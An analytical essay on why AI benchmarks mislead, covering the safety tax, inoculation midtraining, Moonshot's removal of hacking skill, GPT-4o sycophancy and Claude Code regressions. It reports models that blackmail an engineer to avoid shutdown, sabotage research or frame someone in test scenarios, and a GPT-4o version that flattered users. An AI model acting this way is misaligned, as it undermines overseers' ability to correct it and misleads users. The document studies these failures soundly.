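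Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model's scores fell only a little because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain answers. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when the training examples resemble what they would have generated themselves.

#### How much of the loss comes from safety?

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a method for making reasoning models safer, defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. For s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain, the tax is 7.1 points. This definition attributes the entire drop to safety training, but SFT on a small, narrow set of examples can damage other skills whatever the subject, as the mathematics experiments showed. To find out how much of the loss is due to safety, Huang and colleagues would have needed a control, such as a model trained on 1,000 harmless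 questions with equally short reasoning and stock answers. If that model also lost 25 points, most of DirectRefusal's "safety tax" would be the result of learning to give short stock answers.

DirectRefusal's harmful-answer rate of 0.8% may partly reflect training on similar questions. Its questions and the test prompts both come from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, although the test prompts themselves are new to the model. SafeChain comes from a different source. A model that refused every request would score even better, at 0%, so the harmful-answer rate means little without a second test of how often the model refuses harmless requests.

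#### Contrary results and remedies

The SafeChain paper reported that training on SafeChain improved some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues tried to confirm this and found losses on all three benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reviews another study that found a better trade-off with shorter safety reasoning, so short reasoning alone probably does not explain DirectRefusal's damage.

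Researchers have since tried many ways to avoid the loss. During safety training, one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then trains it on selected examples of moderate difficulty, using rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that two earlier remedies, including Lin and colleagues' averaging, still left a slight loss.

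Together, the studies are strong evidence that careless safety training can badly damage a reasoning model. They are weaker evidence about the leading developers, who mix safety training with much other training and can correct a loss in reasoning ability before release. DeepSeek, for example, says the final RL stage of its R1 model was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning.

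### Is the safer model just a weaker one?

A model can also seem safer because it has become less capable. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the prompt asked for "the f word" in Spanish. The original reasoning model gave the right word. After training on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer, but it gave other vulgar words and could no longer produce the right one. If the question had been about making a weapon, a wrong answer like this might have looked like improved safety.

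O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to rule this out in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without learning the bad behaviour in it. Their method adds a stage called midtraining, between the first large-scale training on text and post-training. In this stage, they train the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special context, marked by an invented word. They then train it on harmful advice, with a prompt placing it in that context, and test it without the word. If the method works, the model associates the bad behaviour with the special context and behaves normally elsewhere.

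In the main experiment, a 120-billion-parameter model with special midtraining gave risky advice 21% of the time on questions like those in its training, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but no special midtraining. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

Midtraining might have produced these figures by damaging the model, or by teaching it to ignore everything it learned in the special context. To check, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the harmful advice in four styles: German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose and verse. The models picked up the styles, which they would not have done if they had ignored the training. Capitals and verse carried over less well than with a simpler method, which puts an instruction to give bad advice into the training prompts and leaves it out afterwards.

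The researchers repeated the check with RL. They rewarded the model both for dangerous advice and for obeying precise instructions about the form of its answer, such as avoiding exclamation marks. Its ability to follow such instructions improved steadily and remained when they removed the special context. O'Brien and colleagues also ran a set of capability benchmarks on the finished models, which can reveal a general decline or the loss of a single skill. One of their misbehaviour tests counts refusals, incoherent replies and off-topic replies separately, so that a confused model doesn't distort the result.

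The researchers reported other results that made the method look less impressive, which is a good reason to trust them. Midtraining on documents about a context in which the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misbehaviour, so part of the effect doesn't come from the safety content. The simpler method worked better on questions like those in training and about as well on the broader tests. When the researchers told the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, its rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51%. Settings that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work consistently for a smaller one.

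### Removing one ability on purpose

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to lower its Kimi model's score on attacking software without changing its other scores. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed the model getting steadily better at such attacks as post-training went on, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in RL. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not recall once others had downloaded them, so it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

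Moonshot then compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the removal. Its internal test gives an agent the code of a program such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to exploit the flaw to make the program run code the agent chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

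The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so it is still good at hacking.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company says it removed security data while retaining general coding skills. Checking this requires coding scores for versions trained with and without that data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On an internal coding benchmark, the new model scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. Neither comparison includes a version of the new model trained with the security data. The new model is better at coding than K3, but it might have been better still if that data had been left in.

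A rough calculation suggests that most of the hacking loss was specific. In the equation behind Epoch's index, changes in a score p are measured as changes in ln(p/(1 − p)), and the fall from 90.5% to 81% is a change of 0.80 on that scale. If a general loss of ability explained the whole fall, and Terminal-Bench responds to ability as strongly as the hacking test does, the version without the removal would have scored about 81% on Terminal-Bench. That is nearly 15 points above Claude Opus 5.5, which seems unlikely. A general loss of two or three points is much more plausible, and the calculation doesn't rule it out.

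To say that only hacking was reduced, Moonshot would need to test both versions on at least three other kinds of task:

- **General coding.** This is the most likely place for an unintended loss, because exploiting a flaw and fixing an ordinary bug both require understanding how a program works. Moonshot would also need enough tasks to show that any difference is negligible, which is harder than failing to find one.
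- **Unrelated skills.** Mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following should stay level. If they fell too, the removal would have weakened the model more broadly, or the two training runs would have differed in some other way.
- **Defensive security.** Finding a flaw in order to repair it takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, so a loss here would undercut one of its own reasons for releasing the weights.

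A second hacking benchmark would show whether the drop extends beyond Moonshot's own tasks. The British and American government AI institutes have already tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Evaluators would also have to read the failed attempts, because a model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that doesn't know how. NIST reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. If K3.1 Pro behaves the same way, refusals are unlikely to explain its lower score.

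### Training on the safety test

Safety benchmarks, like coding benchmarks, can mislead when developers train on tasks similar to the test. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this in *Teaching Claude Why*. In most experiments they further trained Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, and they measured how often the model misbehaved in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

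They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on test-like scenarios nearly solved the problem on that test, but it did not reduce the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for bad behaviour in many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

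A very different dataset did better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The model never faces temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved results on the original test as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model had the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles, the rate of bad behaviour on the test was 19%.

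| Training data | Bad behaviour on the test | Misbehaviour in the separate audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 1% | not reduced |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | about 1% | reduced |

The two models score almost the same on the test, so a developer who ran only that test would have had no reason to prefer either one. The comparison would be stronger if someone outside Anthropic had run the audit, because Anthropic wrote both the principles behind the advice data and the standards by which it judges Claude.

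Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Even a broad audit covers only the faults its designers thought to look for. For example, OpenAI had no test for flattery in place when it released an excessively agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025.

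## Releases whose tests missed a decline

OpenAI finished rolling out that version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model got through testing. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

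### GPT-4o in April 2025

At the time, OpenAI checked each new version in four ways:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to follow progress over time.
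- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. They included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

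Some invented numbers show how two harmless changes can do harm together. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where quality is the main reward, approval is how much users are likely to enjoy the answer, and w is the weight on approval. A frank answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If either of two changes alone raises w from 0 to 0.2, the frank answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If both together raise it to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested each change separately would have had no warning.

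The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Of these, a version known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

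The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery, so their apparent agreement with the offline results was weak evidence that the answers had improved. OpenAI had just rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B tests counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore score well in both training and the A/B tests.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI favoured the quantitative results over their impressions and released the model.

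Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

But GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was itself too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. A sycophancy test therefore might not have solved the problem. If the test had only compared HH with GG, it would have measured how much worse HH was, and a model as sycophantic as GG would have passed. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's dangerous capability testing, says in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but also asks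 what they would have shown.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models before release. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a sycophancy score (lower is better) for conversations resembling real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052.

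That improvement calls for some caution, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. Anthropic's experiments with blackmail scenarios showed that training on something close to the test can improve the result without changing behaviour elsewhere. Early measurements on real conversations are more reassuring, with sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

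The system card also shows why one new test is not enough. Sycophancy fell, but gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes further tests that the company had created by October, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

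### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A product can also get worse without any new training. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the Claude model.

| Change | Dates in effect | Result of tests before release |
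|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse performance, much less waiting |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session | 26 March to 10 April | Fault not found |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | No regression |

The instruction to write less is the clearest example of the problem with a small test suite. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. The extra text helped on hard problems but used more computing power, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

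Anthropic released an instruction in the prompt after several weeks of internal testing showed no regression in the evaluations it ran. After more complaints, its engineers took lines out of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of tests. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did 3% worse with the instruction than without it, and Anthropic immediately removed the instruction.

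Removing one line leaves the model's weights and the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the comparison isolates the instruction's effect unusually well. The 3% drop is harder to interpret, because Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. If it means three percentage points on a test of 500 tasks, the model failed 15 more tasks with the instruction, which could partly be chance. An engineer who looks through many evaluations will also sometimes find a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, though by an unknown amount.

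Anthropic also does not name the evaluations in either set. The broader set may have covered a skill missing from the first, or tested the same skill more sensitively. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the original suite was too narrow, which is the most natural reading.

The instruction also can't have caused most of the complaints, because Anthropic began investigating in early March and the instruction was in use for only four days in April. Someone who read only about the 3% drop would misunderstand what most users had noticed.

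#### The reasoning setting and the resumed sessions

The cut in reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had shown the decline. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In the tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic accepted the loss in capability and told users about the change.

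Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and after more complaints Anthropic restored the old default. The tests had correctly shown the direction of the change. They may have underestimated its size on people's real work, or users may have cared more about a small loss than Anthropic expected. A larger suite could have helped measure the loss, particularly if it was concentrated in difficult tasks, but only users could have told Anthropic how much speed they were willing to give up for quality.

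The third fault affected sessions left idle for over an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made an edit. To make old sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

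The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions. A coding benchmark would have done little to reveal the fault, because the model normally works through each task without an hour's break. Anthropic later used two of its models to review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

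Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed how Claude worked in 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions. A model's way of working can change well before its pass rate does. InfoQ reports that the records showed Claude moving from studying code before changing it to editing first. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's analysis, but the symptoms are consistent with it.

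Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line. If a change might make the model less capable, the company will test it for longer and release it gradually. More of its staff will also use the public version of Claude Code.

### The faults in serving Claude in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three bugs affected the servers that run its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes them. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and the third disrupted the step in which the system picks the next token.

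Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line, notice the error when it runs the program, fix it and still pass the test, even though a user would have waited longer and seen the mistake.

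Another reason is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If a fault affects only some requests, then

drop in the overall score = share of requests affected × drop among those requests.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were initially misrouted. If, for illustration, misrouting lowered the success rate on those requests by 10 points, the overall score would have fallen by 0.08 points, which is less than one question on a benchmark of 1,000. Even at the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the score would have fallen by 1.6 points. Ordinary variation between runs can easily hide a change of that size, and scores from tests on servers without the fault would not have fallen.

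The fault was much more obvious to some users. McAllister reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and their next messages were likely to go to the same servers. So a few users could repeatedly get poor responses while the average hardly changed. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs.

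Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise, because the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, and even a perfect check of the model servers would not have revealed them.

### Which of these failures more benchmarks would fix

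The instruction to write less is the clearest case where more benchmarks would have helped. Anthropic's broader set of evaluations included one that showed the decline, and running it before release would have given the company a reason to hold back the change.

Reporting many benchmarks would also have helped with sycophancy, but only if OpenAI had been prepared to act on the results. It went ahead with the April release despite its testers' doubts, and it rarely used its existing tests for deception to stop a release. It might also have disregarded a poor sycophancy score if the results in mathematics, coding and A/B tests were good. A simple average would have made that more likely, because the good results would have hidden the poor one.

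A benchmark that is too noisy needs more questions or repeated runs. Adding equally noisy benchmarks helps only if the fault lowers scores on many of them and someone looks at the results together. Benchmarks are the wrong tool for finding some faults. The fault in picking tokens, for example, sometimes excluded the most likely token. Engineers can test for that directly by giving the software a list of probabilities and checking that it keeps the most likely token, and a single wrong result reveals a bug. InfoQ quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of such tests and by Anthropic's plan to rely more on evaluations instead.

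Benchmarks that begin in a new session and run without a pause would have given normal scores despite the fault in resumed sessions, however many Anthropic ran. Anthropic needed a test that stopped halfway through a task, waited for over an hour and then continued, using the version of Claude Code that customers had. One long task run this way would have been enough, as long as someone checked whether the earlier reasoning was still there.

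### What the companies' accounts leave out

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to disclose. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But OpenAI's version suggests that testers had only a vague unease, while the newspaper's suggests that they had identified the problem and were overruled.

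Outsiders can't check everything Anthropic says either, including its claim that it never deliberately makes its models worse. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the real purpose of deleting old reasoning was to save money. Another user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit, and that a workaround improved the results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's experience is weak evidence. LeadDev, a trade publication, quotes a technology executive who welcomed the report but pointed out that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

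These reports are also a badly skewed sample of releases, so they can show how testing fails but not how often. Companies write them when users complain loudly enough. Nobody investigates a change that passes a narrow set of tests and does no harm, and a decline that no user notices goes unreported. Anthropic doesn't say how many earlier prompt changes passed similar tests without causing trouble.

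Complaints are not always a reliable sign of a large fault. Tibo and the Codex team at OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its coding agent, was getting worse (*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, 2025). They found several smaller problems and some changes in behaviour over time, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Claims in 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse were also open to dispute.

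## Apparent declines that came from the test

By July 2023, many GPT-4 users were convinced that the model had got worse. Peter Welinder of OpenAI replied that each new version was smarter than the last, and suggested that people notice more flaws as they use a model more heavily (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI*). Within a week, a paper from Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm the decline.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had kept available, one from March and one from June. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

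### 500 numbers, all of them prime

Every number in the test was prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers, which can be divided into smaller factors. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The two GPT-3.5 versions did the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were guessing and "equally awful" at the task.

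In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor suggested that OpenAI may have happened to train GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March, which changed its default answer from "yes" to "no". Nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

The replies also suggest that the March version was not testing whether the numbers were prime. When asked about 19997, it listed the primes to try and wrote that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. Chen and colleagues later published another reply about 19997 in which the model wrote out the divisions. That is weak evidence of real checking, because 19997 is prime and the model could give the right answer without using the results. A composite number is a better test. When asked about 4323, the March version wrote that 4323 divided by 3 is 1441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1441 is exactly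 4323. It made the same mistake with 11 and concluded that the number was prime.

### The revised figures

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, this time from 84.0% to 51.1%. The first version of the paper called the March model "very good" at identifying primes, while a later workshop version, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, calls it "reasonable".

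With equal numbers of each kind, the overall accuracy is the average of the two separate accuracies:

accuracy = (accuracy on primes + accuracy on composites) / 2.

If accuracy on the primes was the same as in the first test, accuracy on composites must have been 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4% in March and 2 × 51.1 − 2.4 = 99.8% in June.

| Numbers in the test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
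| Composites only (calculated) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The two sides agree that the June version called nearly every number composite, but they disagree about March. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version called almost every composite number prime, while the revised figures imply that it correctly identified seven in ten composites.

The difference probably comes from which composites each team chose. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by a shortcut such as looking at the last digit. Their numbers were between 1,000 and 20,000, and only about 5% of the composites in that range pass this filter. Chen and colleagues did not exclude small factors; their composites included 4323, which is divisible by 3.

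Easy composites can raise a score a lot. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would get all the primes right and about 67% of a random sample of composites. Its overall accuracy would be about 84%. The March version scored 84.0%. It may not have used this rule, and the composites may not have been a random sample, but a model could get that score without being able to find any factor other than 2 or 5.

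On ordinary numbers, the March version was clearly more useful than the June version, which gave the same answer to nearly everything. Neither version was useful on the hard composites. The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% therefore greatly exaggerated a real decline, and the claim that the two versions were "equally awful" is true only for numbers chosen to be difficult.

### Counting and code

The decline on another task in the revised paper is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as it does for 19 (82, 68, 100, 1). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version usually answered that there was exactly one happy number.

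They also ran this task without the instruction to think step by step.

| Happy-number prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without an instruction to write out its working, the June version did slightly better than the March one at counting happy numbers. Adding the instruction raised the March version's score by 56.6 points and the June version's by only 3.2. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its working when told to. On the prime questions, its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4, and Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed this change in their own tests. Anyone who relied on that prompt got much worse answers in June. But the scores don't show whether the June version could still count happy numbers with a different prompt that made it write out the steps.

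The large fall on the code test came from a trivial change in formatting. Chen and colleagues used 50 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and told the model to reply with the code only. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March version's replies but only 10% of the June version's. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A chat window uses these marks to display code in a box, but they stop the reply from running as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper never checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%, which turned a fall of 42 points into a gain of 18. With only 50 problems, that gain amounts to nine more solved, so its exact size is uncertain.

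The revised paper covers more tasks, with mixed results. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on a medical licensing exam and rose by about 2 points on visual puzzles. On questions that it had to answer by searching Wikipedia through a program called LangChain, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version could answer some of those questions, but it wrote its replies in a form that LangChain couldn't read.

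Chen and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. The shorter replies to the step-by-step prompts support this, but their other evidence is mixed. In one test, the share of replies that followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June version consistently capitalised the first letter. Performance on three simple formatting instructions changed by 4 points or less, but fell by 24 points when the model had to follow two of them together. In the LangChain test, the June version followed the format better. A general claim about following instructions, like one about mathematics, can depend on a narrow choice of tests.

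### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that people had confused capability, which is what a model can do, with behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. In their account, a model gets its capabilities from the first large-scale training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers then fine-tune the model regularly, which changes its behaviour and can bring out capabilities or suppress them.

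One way to make the distinction precise is to define capability on a task as the best accuracy that any reasonable prompt p can produce:

capability = max over p of accuracy(p).

A score from one prompt gives only a lower limit on a model's capability, provided the model isn't guessing or repeating memorised answers. A researcher who tested the March version on happy numbers without the step-by-step instruction would have put its capability at 27%, when it was at least 83.6%. To show that the June version had lost the capability, Chen and colleagues would have had to try many other prompts and get poor results from all of them. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor could not show that the capability had survived. They showed that the evidence for a loss was weak, which was enough to answer the headlines.

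Their account also oversimplifies training. Huan and colleagues' RL run greatly raised a model's mathematics scores, and the gain probably didn't all come from format. If later training can add capability, it can presumably remove some too, so a developer can't assume that every decline after fine-tuning is only a change in behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a loss of capability. If a company had written software that ran GPT-4's code exactly as the model returned it, the software would have worked on problems like those in the test about half the time in March and a tenth of the time in June. This would have happened even though the code had improved. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia who had built software on GPT, told Scientific American that when a model's behaviour changes, "your whole application that you built on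 top starts misbehaving".

OpenAI let developers stay on an older version, but only for a few months. Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but still asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that kept changing in undocumented ways. The strict code test was more relevant to those developers, while anyone asking whether GPT-4 had become a worse programmer needed the version with the formatting removed. Running both would have answered both questions with little extra work.

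### A benchmark that changed between runs

There was a similar argument about Claude in April 2026. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving it from second place to tenth. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, found that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks in both runs, Claude's score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change seemed to come from a single result that nobody had repeated. VentureBeat does not explain why the first run has two scores, 83.3% and 87.6%, for what should be the same six tasks. If every task counts equally, the 24 new tasks had an average score of about 64%, so they were harder.

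Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory Welinder had put forward three years earlier, that people were getting used to the model and noticing more of its flaws. This time the complaints had a better basis, because Anthropic confirmed later that month that changes to Claude Code had made it worse. BridgeMind's comparison was bad evidence for a decline, but that did not mean users were imagining the decline.

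### One harmless explanation that was tested and one that wasn't

Developers have an incentive to blame the test when their model's score drops on one benchmark. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), of the Chinese company Baidu, blamed the test twice in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, with much better evidence the first time.

In the first case, Li and colleagues trained a model on another 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.3 to 25.1 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A large loss of reasoning ability would be odd alongside gains in mathematics and code, so they read the replies, concentrating on 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers. After the extra training, 69.3% of the extracted answers began with the correct one, up from 50.4%. However, the scoring program accepted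 only 37.3% of these correct answers, compared with 99.8% before, because the model often kept writing after it had answered. The model's score on those questions was therefore 25.9% (69.3% of 37.3%).

Li and colleagues traced the problem to their training code, which had ignored the model's errors in predicting the end-of-document marker, so the model had no direct training in when to stop. When they repeated the training with only this corrected, the BBH score rose to 66.4, as this explanation predicted. The share of answers that began correctly stayed at 69.3%, and the scoring program now accepted 99.7% of them. The model had a real fault, since few users want an answer followed by part of an unrelated web page, but its reasoning had not declined.

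#### The drop on GSM8K

The second case began with a different checkpoint that was weak at mathematics. Li and colleagues trained it on another 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of which were computer-generated mathematics exercises. In the targeted run, they favoured exercises that required combinations of steps the model was bad at. In a control run, they drew exercises from the same pool without favouring any.

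| Benchmark | Before | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 69.67 | 69.90 | 68.61 |
| MathQA | 52.16 | 52.53 | 53.27 |
| MATH | 41.92 | 42.48 | 42.82 |
| RACE (reading) | 44.69 | 43.44 | 43.73 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 48.00 | 47.80 | 46.00 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 36.59 | 37.80 | 40.85 |

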